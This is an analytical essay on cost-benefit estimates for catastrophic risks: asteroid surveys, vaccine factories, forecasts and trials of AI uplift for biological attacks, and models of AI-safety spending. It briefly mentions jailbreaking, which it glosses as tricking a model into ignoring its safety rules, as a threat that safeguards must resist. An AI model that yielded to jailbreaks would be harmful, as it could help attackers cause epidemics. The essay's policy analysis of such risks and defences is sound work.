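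NASA is now building a telescope of this kind, a half-metre infrared telescope called NEO Surveyor, which grew out of a proposal called NEOCam. A report described by SpaceNews concluded that ground telescopes and networks of small satellites could not compete with such a telescope on detection or cost. In 2022, NASA set a development budget of $1.2 billion and committed to a launch by June 2028. The budget is about twice what Stokes and colleagues had allowed for development, though the five-year benefits would still exceed the cost. They had also assumed a start in January 2023. By 2025, astronomers had found about 11,000 asteroids over 140 metres, roughly 45% of the estimated total.

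### Vaccine factories built in advance

An asteroid survey can help prevent a disaster, whereas spare vaccine capacity leaves the probability of a pandemic unchanged but lowers the deaths D and the economic loss L in the benefit formula.

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) proposes building factories in advance that could make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year, divided between mRNA and other vaccines. During Covid, about two years passed between detecting the virus and producing enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population. Most of that time went into expanding production rather than discovering or approving vaccines. Drug companies would rent the factories between pandemics. When a pandemic came, the factories would start production before regulators had approved any vaccine, and much of the output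 would therefore be wasted.

They model the size of outbreaks with Marani and colleagues' curve, cut off at 17.8 deaths a year per thousand people, a limit based on the highest credible death toll for the 1918 influenza. They put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid at about 1% a year, lower than Marani and colleagues' 1.7%.

They then estimate three kinds of loss. They value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide figure. For economic output, they fit a line to five outbreaks: the 1918 influenza, SARS, Ebola, Zika and Covid. On this line, an outbreak ten times as intense causes about three times the percentage loss of world output. They assume that losses from closed schools rise in proportion to lost output. The expected losses from the next pandemic at least half as intense as Covid have a combined present value of $8.4 trillion.

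The output line fits poorly for large pandemics. It implies a yearly loss of about 1.2% of world output for Covid, when the actual figure was 3.6%, and about 4.7% for the 1918 influenza, when the actual figure was 2.0%. These errors matter less because deaths make up about three quarters of expected pandemic losses in the model.

The results in the table are present values at a 4% discount rate. The alternative to the programme is to rush to build factories after the pandemic begins.

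| | With advance capacity | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, after rental income | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion |
| Benefit | $785 billion | $246 billion | $539 billion |
| Net benefit | $735 billion | $231 billion | $504 billion |

The programme costs $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year to maintain, but it saves about $32 billion in emergency spending during the pandemic. It also gets the world to 70% vaccination about seven months sooner. Each extra dollar of cost brings about $15 in extra benefit, and the total extra benefit equals 6.4% of the expected losses from the next pandemic. At the model's rates, about a third of the benefit comes from pandemics in the next ten years and about 85% from those in the next fifty, so much of it would go to people alive now.

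The return on each additional dollar falls as the programme grows. The first $30 billion of up-front spending yields a net gain of $303 billion. The next $30 billion adds about $200 billion, and a further $53 billion adds another $200 billion.

Glennerster and colleagues also calculated the break-even value of each main input. The programme would still pass a benefit-cost test if pandemics were a tenth as frequent as they assume, and would fail only at about a twentieth. It would pass even if they gave no value to the deaths avoided. Their assumption that rent covers 70% of the cost of the factories looks optimistic for so much spare capacity. With no rent, their formula gives an extra cost of about $140 billion instead of $35 billion, but the net gain is still about $400 billion.

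The economists observed the delays during Covid and took the factory costs from news reports and interviews with industry experts. They assumed that there is an 80% chance that at least one vaccine works, that vaccines can prevent half of the losses, and that the pandemic ends once 70% of people are vaccinated, though Covid kept spreading in countries that had passed that level. Lowering the preventable share of losses to 30% reduces the net gain to $288 billion.

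The model also assumes that governments will keep the factories ready for a pandemic that may be decades away. Companies reportedly began closing mRNA production lines soon after demand for Covid vaccines fell. During Covid, the American manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions failed to deliver on its reserve contracts because of contamination. Glennerster and colleagues suggest using the reserve factories for other vaccines between pandemics, partly to show that they still work.

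Individual countries have a reason to act even if others do not. The economists estimate that running a programme alone would gain the US $61 billion, or $183 a person, and Brazil $15 billion, or $70 a person.

### Did better-prepared countries lose fewer lives?

Covid also made it possible to compare preparedness with actual deaths. In 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first and later recorded more than a million Covid deaths.

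Early studies compared the preparedness scores with reported deaths and generally found no sign that preparedness helped. Some found more deaths in countries with higher scores. The comparison is biased against preparedness because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations, for whom Covid was far deadlier, and because they record deaths more completely. Suppose Covid kills 2,000 people per million in a well-prepared country that records 95% of the deaths, and 3,000 per million in a poorly prepared one that records 20%. The reported rates are 1,900 and 600, so the better-prepared country appears to have had about three times the death rate.

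Ledesma and colleagues (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023) corrected for both biases by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, and adjusting for age. With these corrections, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower death rates. But another study that adjusted for age, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (*The Lancet*, 2022), found no clear link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. It found lower infection rates where people had more trust in their government and in each other.

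These studies measure deaths directly, so their results do not depend on assuming that governments respond well. But it is hard to know how many people would have died without pandemic planning, because countries with high scores also tend to be richer and have better hospitals, which might have saved lives anyway. The scores also don't include the cost of improving them, so even a reliable link between scores and deaths would not show how many lives another billion dollars would save.

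### Why these methods do not carry over to AI

Analysts can calculate how much asteroid surveys reduce risk because astronomers can count the dangerous objects, which follow known physical laws and do not react to being watched. The share of asteroids already catalogued measures the surveys' progress, and analysts can use it directly to calculate the remaining chance of an unwarned impact. The vaccine calculation relies more on assumptions, but it can still use a record of past epidemics, known production costs and a delay that the world has already experienced.

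AI risk has no such population to count, and measures of progress in AI safety do not convert into risk in the same way. For example, a developer can measure how often a system passes a safety test, but nobody knows how much a higher pass rate lowers the probability of catastrophe.

The frequency of deliberate pandemics can't be estimated from the historical record, and attackers could choose a pathogen that is hard to vaccinate against. Vaccine factories built for natural pandemics could still be used against an engineered one. The programme's benefits exceed its costs even when only natural pandemics are counted, so a government can approve it without estimating the chance of an attack and treat any protection against one as an extra benefit. This reasoning doesn't apply to measures that work only against attackers, such as checking whether customers who order synthetic DNA have a legitimate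 use for it.

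## Forecasts and experiments on AI-related biological risk

Researchers have asked specialists how much AI might raise the risk of an engineered epidemic and how much particular safeguards might lower it. The largest such survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then re-estimated it under various assumptions about what AI could do and which safeguards were in place.

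| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The survey included 13 scenarios for AI's abilities, and several others raised the median forecast about as much as the virology test did. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

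The last row combines three safeguards. AI developers would have to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. They would also have to defend the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders for anything suspicious.

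### The most the safeguards could cost

The package lowers the median annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying that reduction by 100,000 deaths gives an average of 850 deaths avoided worldwide each year. This is a conservative estimate, because an epidemic must kill at least 100,000 people to count.

For a more typical size, Righetti (2025) modelled epidemics started by individuals or very small groups in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and estimated about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. The table applies the 0.85-point reduction to both sizes. It values a death at $1.3 million for the whole world, as Glennerster and colleagues do, and at $14.2 million for Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population.

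| Who counts | Deaths per epidemic | Deaths avoided a year, on average | Break-even cost of the package, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 850 | $1.1 billion |
| Everyone | 2.5 million | 21,000 | $28 billion |
| US residents | 100,000 | 34 | $0.5 billion |
| US residents | 2.5 million | 850 | $12 billion |

Counting economic losses would raise these ceilings. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, deaths make up about three quarters of expected pandemic losses, so including the rest would add about a third to the worldwide figures. The ceilings differ almost 60-fold even though every row uses the same change in probability.

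The survey did not cover what the safeguards would cost, but one part of the package seems inexpensive. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer has a legitimate reason to buy a flagged sequence. The lower worldwide ceiling of $1.1 billion would pay for more than 800 million such checks a year. Even so, the paper identifies cost as a major barrier to wider screening, perhaps because the company pays for a check that benefits everyone.

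The cost of restricting AI models is harder to estimate. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, and a ban on publishing advanced models would take free tools away from researchers and businesses. If those losses exceeded $28 billion a year, the package would fail the benefit-cost test in every row of the table, however cheap the DNA screening was.

The 0.85-point reduction also can't be divided among the measures. A government that wants to fund only DNA screening needs to know how much screening would achieve by itself, and how much of it would happen anyway. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes American screening as largely voluntary for decades but now moving towards binding rules. If such rules pass regardless, the other measures should get credit only for the risk they remove beyond what screening removes. A single country can't achieve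 the full reduction either, since the survey assumed major economies would act together.

### A reduction under a hypothetical

The experts estimated the effect of the safeguards in a world where AI already lets half of non-experts make influenza virus. In that world, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk, and the package removes 0.85 percentage points. If there is only a 10% chance that AI will have this ability in 2028, and the package does nothing otherwise, the expected reduction is 0.085 percentage points and every ceiling in the table falls to a tenth of its value.

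Applying the 68% relative reduction to the 0.3% baseline would be a mistake, because the safeguards in the survey mostly remove risk added by AI, and the baseline may contain little of that risk. DNA screening might still stop some attackers who don't use AI, but these medians don't show how many.

Subtracting one median from another can also misstate the risk reduction. Suppose three experts estimate the risk without safeguards at 0.2%, 1.25% and 5%, and the risk with them at 0.1%, 0.4% and 4.9%. The median risk falls by 0.85 percentage points, but the median of the experts' individual reductions is only 0.1 points. The average reduction, which the benefit-cost formula needs, is 0.35 points. If the third expert instead thought that the safeguards would lower the risk from 5% to 1%, the median risks would stay the same, but the average reduction would be 1.65 points. An analyst needs each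 expert's pair of answers to calculate the average reduction.

### A cross-check from a model of lone attackers

Righetti found a similar change in probability with a different method. His model multiplies the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by the share who would try, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. The inputs come from past cases, interviews and a forecasting survey. In the scenario he examines most closely, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% without added safeguards.

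The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try.

The increase of about 0.85 percentage points matches the effect of the safeguards in the survey. This is partly a coincidence, because Righetti leaves out states, larger groups and accidents. His ranges are also very wide. The 90% range for the probability with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI help.

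Righetti puts the added harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, and points out that this meets the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The two figures imply a value of about $8.3 million per death, which is close to what rich countries use. At $1.3 million per death, the same harm comes to $16 billion.

However, 12,000 is the difference between two medians, 2,000 and 14,000 deaths a year, and the averages are higher. With AI help, the 90% range is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the uncertainty is roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about four times the median of 14,000, or nearly 60,000. An analyst who uses Righetti's medians as expected values would set the ceiling for safeguards several times too low.

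### A test that AI passed years early

The 1.5% forecast was conditional on AI matching a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems that arise in virology experiments. The median participant thought this would not happen until after 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the team by April 2025. As in the 2022 tournament, forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

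Taken literally, the survey then implies a risk of 1.5% a year for 2028 rather than 0.3%. This assumes that the test score indicates the capabilities the experts had in mind. An expert who expects AI to need more than five years to reach a score may picture a much more capable system, one that can also guide a beginner through practical work. A model that answers written questions better than virologists can still be poor at teaching laboratory work.

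### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biological questions switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that involve skills used in constructing viruses. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

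The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

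Novices with AI did somewhat better on smaller measures. They had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis chosen only after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task. The 95% range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

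The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 300 to 400 people in each group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore describes the result as giving "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

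The trial's 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the AI group, which excludes the 10-point increase in Righetti's scenario. His scenario also concerns influenza, which Active Site considers harder to build than the harmless virus in the trial. So mid-2025 models had probably not reached his threshold, at least for beginners with eight weeks to work. They were even further from enabling half of non-experts, as in the survey question about safeguards.

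### How the result changed the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most of those asked expected far more success in both groups than occurred.

| | Internet only | With AI |
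|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, although the groups were so small that the differences could be due to chance. The virologists overestimated beginners' success rates the most, but their medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, which is near the later pooled estimate of 1.4-fold. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

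The forecasters also estimated the risk that an accidental release or an attack would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Lipsitch and Inglesby's accident rates, applied to 14 laboratories, imply a 0.14% to 1.4% chance per year of a pandemic from accidents there alone, so if those rates are right, many of the forecasts were too low.

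Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the result of the trial and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change is uncertain because the main text of Parry and colleagues gives the first median for all 77 forecasters as 0.3%, but a footnote gives it as 0.2%. The choice of which forecasters to include may therefore affect the median as much as the trial result did.

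A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated risk still matters for a budget. If a programme would eliminate the whole risk, its worldwide break-even cost drops from $390 million to $260 million a year, assuming 100,000 deaths per outbreak and $1.3 million per death. The trial could therefore change the decision about a programme that costs $300 million a year, even though it did not make an outbreak less likely. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and employs one of the trial's leaders.

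### From novice skill to the risk of an outbreak

The forecasters also considered how a repeat of the trial with newer models would change their forecasts. Their median estimate of yearly outbreak risk would be 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. The estimate therefore rises by about 0.2 percentage points for each additional 10 percentage points of success. The 1.3% estimate is close to the 1.25% that the earlier panel gave for a world where half of non-experts could make influenza virus.

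An analyst could use this relationship to put a money value on a trial result. A safeguard that kept novices' success rate 10 percentage points lower would prevent about 200 deaths a year on average at the minimum outbreak size, worth about $260 million at the worldwide value.

But the forecasters' answers give reason to doubt the relationship. Before the trial, they expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed in 2025, and they put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. When asked to assume a slightly lower success rate of 25% in 2026, they put the risk at 0.7%. AI had also matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test months before this survey, which should have moved the risk towards 1.5% if the earlier panel's forecast was right. The medians come from different panels, and some forecasters may not have known about the test, but people may also overreact when a question asks them to assume a single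 ability. If so, the estimates of both the rise to 1.25% and the value of the safeguards that reverse it are too high.

The trial measured only one of the factors that determine the risk of an epidemic, which is whether beginners can complete certain tasks in an equipped laboratory. It did not measure how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they could obtain what they need, or how far a disease would spread. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and tested the skills separately, so a participant who finished the core tasks had not shown that they could carry out a whole project. These features made the trial easier than a real attempt, but others made it harder, including the eight-week limit and the rule against working on the tasks outside the sessions.

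An average over 153 volunteers is also a poor guide to rare individuals. In Righetti's baseline, about 1% of science graduates could already make a virus, and a trial with 76 people in each group is too small to measure that share or to detect whether AI has doubled it. METR notes that the trial addressed only help for novices, and that it will be much harder to study whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons. Evidence that novices gained little does not lower the part of the baseline that comes from experts.

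### Newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models have improved since. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from SecureBio and Scale AI, supports this warning. It reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology tasks done at a computer. That effect is much larger than any in the Active Site trial, but the tasks didn't involve practical work.

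*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine why people had failed. It focused on a core task that required a correct plan before any practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who started the task as choosing suitable materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Much of the failure therefore happened at the planning stage, where the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

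If all 60 had followed a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That probably overstates the gain, because the people who found a good plan in 2025 may also have been better at practical work. Overall success would have risen less, since only 18% of the AI group completed another of the core tasks. Still, this rough calculation weakens the case for treating the trial as proof of a lasting practical barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue on more general grounds that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

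The forecasters expected slow change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Under the relationship they gave between completion rates and risk, that increase would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. They made these predictions before the reanalysis. Forecasters had already underestimated the pace of AI progress on the virology test and overestimated AI's effect in the trial, so their record gives little indication of whether these predictions are too high or too low.

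Repeating the trial would help, but the results will always lag behind the technology. The first trial took a team of four more than a year, and METR counted four new leading models released while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because safeguards take months to build. A government that follows this advice has to pay for part of the package while its best evidence is about models that developers have already replaced.

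## Prevention budgets that assume the size of the risk reduction

Several researchers have proposed large budgets for preventing catastrophes without waiting for trials. They assume how much the money would reduce the risk, then calculate whether that reduction is worth the cost. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics, nuclear war and AI together, and the economist Charles Jones does it for AI alone.

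### A 0.1-point cut for $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley recommend a package that they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They assume that the package lowers the ten-year chance of a global catastrophe, defined as at least 5 billion deaths, by at least 0.1 percentage points from their baseline of about 1.85%.

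| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each American's chance of dying if it happens | 5 billion ÷ 9 billion people | 5/9 |
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per statistical life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Present value at a 7% discount rate | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |

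Most of these choices are cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the transport department's range for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate that US agencies had to use. The calculation puts all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end, and it leaves out economic losses, deaths abroad and smaller disasters. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

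The break-even reduction is 0.1 × 400/646, or about 0.062 points (roughly 3% of the baseline). Counting only people alive today raises it to 0.077 points, or 4%. With the transport department's main value of a statistical life for 2021, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, it falls to 0.025 points. A health economist might reject the value of a statistical life and instead value each year of healthy life at $100,000. The 0.1-point cut is then worth $412 billion by Shulman and Thornley's calculation, so the package barely passes. At $50,000 a year, a figure American researchers have often cited, it would fail.

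To argue that a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ in everything we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and call this a low bar. This makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it, because preventing a catastrophe in 1 in 1,000 worlds is the same as reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

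The paper's best estimate is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Against a baseline of 1.85%, that means preventing 27% of all global catastrophes from the three causes. The package needs to prevent only 3% to break even, so someone can reject the 27% figure and still support it. The estimate matters more for the size of the budget. If the reduction is 0.5 points, the benefits are at least five times the costs, which would suggest looking for more measures to fund.

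A smaller country with a fifth of the US population and half the US value of a statistical life would get a tenth of the benefit from the same risk reduction. For that country to break even, the same package would have to lower the global risk by about 0.62 percentage points, a third of the baseline. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost. Their example is a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

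### Pandemic money and AI risk

Shulman and Thornley itemise $320 billion in costs, about 94% of it for biological threats. The largest item, $176 billion, extends a pandemic preparedness plan from the five years that the Biden administration had budgeted to ten. Another $122 billion would pay for a national network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Nuclear risk and AI get up to $10 billion each.

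The baseline is divided very differently. It combines Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, which are 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. The table converts each estimate to a decade and shows how much of its target risk each part of the budget must remove to break even, if a 0.1-percentage-point reduction is worth $646 billion.

| Part of the package | Cost | Share of cost | Ten-year baseline | Share of baseline | Break-even relative reduction |
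|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | $300 billion | 94% | 0.30% | 16% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 3% | 0.51% | 27% | 0.3% |
| AI | $10 billion | 3% | 1.05% | 56% | 0.15% |

The AI spending would be worthwhile if it prevented 1 in 700 AI catastrophes, but the biological spending would have to prevent about 1 in 7 engineered pandemics of this size. Counting only people alive today raises each requirement by a quarter, to 19% for the biological part. The average for the whole package doesn't show this difference. A government could confidently fund the AI and nuclear parts and still doubt that the rest, which is most of the budget, is justified on these grounds.

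The split also makes the preferred estimate of 0.5 points harder to believe. Even if the biological measures eliminated engineered pandemics, they would remove only 0.30 points. The other 0.2 points would have to come from the $20 billion for AI and nuclear war, and more if the biological measures were imperfect. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about how their nuclear measures would work, because the dynamics are complex. Their pandemic baseline is probably too low, though, because Ord's 3% covers only existential catastrophes, and a pandemic could kill 5 billion people without being one. If the baseline were twice as high, the biological measures would need to remove about 7.5% of the risk.

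Shulman and Thornley also argue for the biological spending without relying on unprecedented events. They cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, and they take the historical rate of such pandemics to be one a century, or 1% a year. Cutting that risk by 20%, or 0.2 percentage points, would then be worth $32 billion a year. The biological measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they must remove about 19% of the risk to break even. Shulman and Thornley consider a 20% cut easily achievable.

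This is the stronger argument, because an analyst can defend the baseline from historical records. The required cut falls to 11% if the annual probability of a pandemic as intense as Covid is 1.7%, as on Marani and colleagues' curve, and to 5% if it is about 4%, the upper end of the simulated estimates. The $16 trillion estimate may also be too low, since it is based on 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed total later passed 1.2 million. But the 20% cut is still an assumption. The vaccine factories that Glennerster and colleagues studied in much more detail would avoid about 6% of expected pandemic losses, although they would cost far less than $300 billion.

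In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume a much smaller effect on the worst pandemics. They price a century of worldwide improvements to human and animal health systems at $250 billion, based on a World Bank estimate that these would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They assume the improvements would cut the risk of human extinction by only 1%, because attackers would probably design a pathogen in that class to defeat medical countermeasures. They apply that cut to three baselines: a survey of conference participants (0.05% to 2% a century), the laboratory accident estimates with an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that a pandemic leads to extinction, and a power law fitted to deaths from terrorism and war. If all future generations count, saving a year of life costs between $0.13 and $1,600. If future benefits are discounted at 5% a year, so that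 mostly people alive now and in the near future count, the cost is $1,300 to $52,000 with the survey baseline but $190,000 to $16 million with the other two. At that discount rate, the programme is good value by the standards of rich countries' healthcare only if the survey is roughly right. If $300 billion of American measures also removed only 1% of the risk of an engineered global catastrophe, that would be a fifteenth of the 15% reduction that Shulman and Thornley's biological budget requires, and the case for the budget would have to rest on the Covid argument.

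### Jones's model of AI spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts with Covid. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in lost economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. The comparison suggests how much people will sacrifice for safety, although Jones does not argue that 4% was the right amount. It leaves out how much spending would reduce AI risk, so he builds a model that includes it.

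A typical person has income y over a period of T years, spends x of it on AI safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction, or utility, that the person gets from consumption during the period, V is the utility of the rest of their life, and β is a discount factor. V covers only the person's own life, so future generations count for nothing in the main results. Spending lowers the risk along a curve:

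δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ax)

The risk with no spending is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, so even unlimited spending leaves (1 − φ) × δ₀. The constant a determines how quickly spending reduces the removable risk. Jones sets a through a more intuitive number, ξ, the share of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on safety.

In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are one half, so half the risk is removable and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that portion. This lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones says in slides from August 2025. The values of δ₀, φ and ξ don't come from data. Jones describes his 1% as conservative, and it is well below the AI researchers' median estimates.

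The person should keep spending until the utility lost from the last dollar of consumption equals the utility gained from the extra chance of survival:

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Substituting the risk curve gives

e^(ax) = a × φδ₀ × βV / u′(y − x)

The part φδ₀ × βV / u′ is what the person would pay to remove all of the removable risk. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have 30 left after ten years, which reduces the value to 135 years of consumption, and discounting reduces it to about 120. The removable risk is 0.5%, so removing all of it is worth 0.5% of 120 years, or 0.6 years of consumption. The model treats consumption and GDP as equal.

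With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable.

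Jones then runs 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random. The initial risk ranges from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, and ξ from 0% to 99%, with every value in each range equally likely. The value of a life and the length of the period also vary. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP a year. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, and they would be probabilities about the world only if there were a reason to think that spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove 10% of the removable risk as 90%.

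### Ten years of spending against one year of value

The baseline result fails a simple check, because the person pays about four times what the protection is worth to them. Removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two thirds of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP. The result also conflicts with the figures in Jones's introduction, which imply that a person would pay $100,000, a little over one year's GDP per head, to avoid a 1% risk of death completely. In the model, they pay more than that to remove a third of the risk.

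The cause is a mismatch of units. When Jones sets the effectiveness of spending, an income of 1 means GDP over the whole ten-year period, so one year's GDP is 0.1. When he sets the value of life at 180, the unit is one year's consumption. In ten-year units, a life is worth 18, so using 180 makes the value of survival ten times too high relative to the money spent on it.

The same mismatch affects his rule for when to spend nothing. Jones derives that the best amount is zero if

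ξ × T × (willingness to pay) < 1

The factor T does not belong in this product. ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP removes, and willingness to pay is measured in years of GDP, so multiplying the two already gives the benefit of spending one year's GDP, which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 years of GDP in the baseline. Including T = 10 raises this to 3, which makes spending seem clearly worthwhile. Without T, even the first dollars, which are the most effective, return only about 42 cents each, so the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero.

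Two outside checks support this result. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari restates Jones's condition in dollars. With a life valued at $10 million, people should keep spending until one more dollar per person lowers the extinction risk by only 1 in 10 million. At Jones's baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $86,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, or an average of 1 in 34 million per dollar. Even the first dollar lowers it by only about 1 in 25 million, which is short of the threshold. Lashkari does not draw this conclusion, but he puts double question marks beside the step from Jones's rough estimate to an amount of spending.

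The second check comes from computer security research. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Jones's risk curve has the same property. If W is the value of removing all the removable risk and k measures effectiveness, the best amount as a share of W is at most ln(kW)/(kW), which never exceeds 1/e, or 37%. With W at 0.6 of a year's GDP, the limit is 0.22 of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years, so no value of ξ could justify 15.8%.

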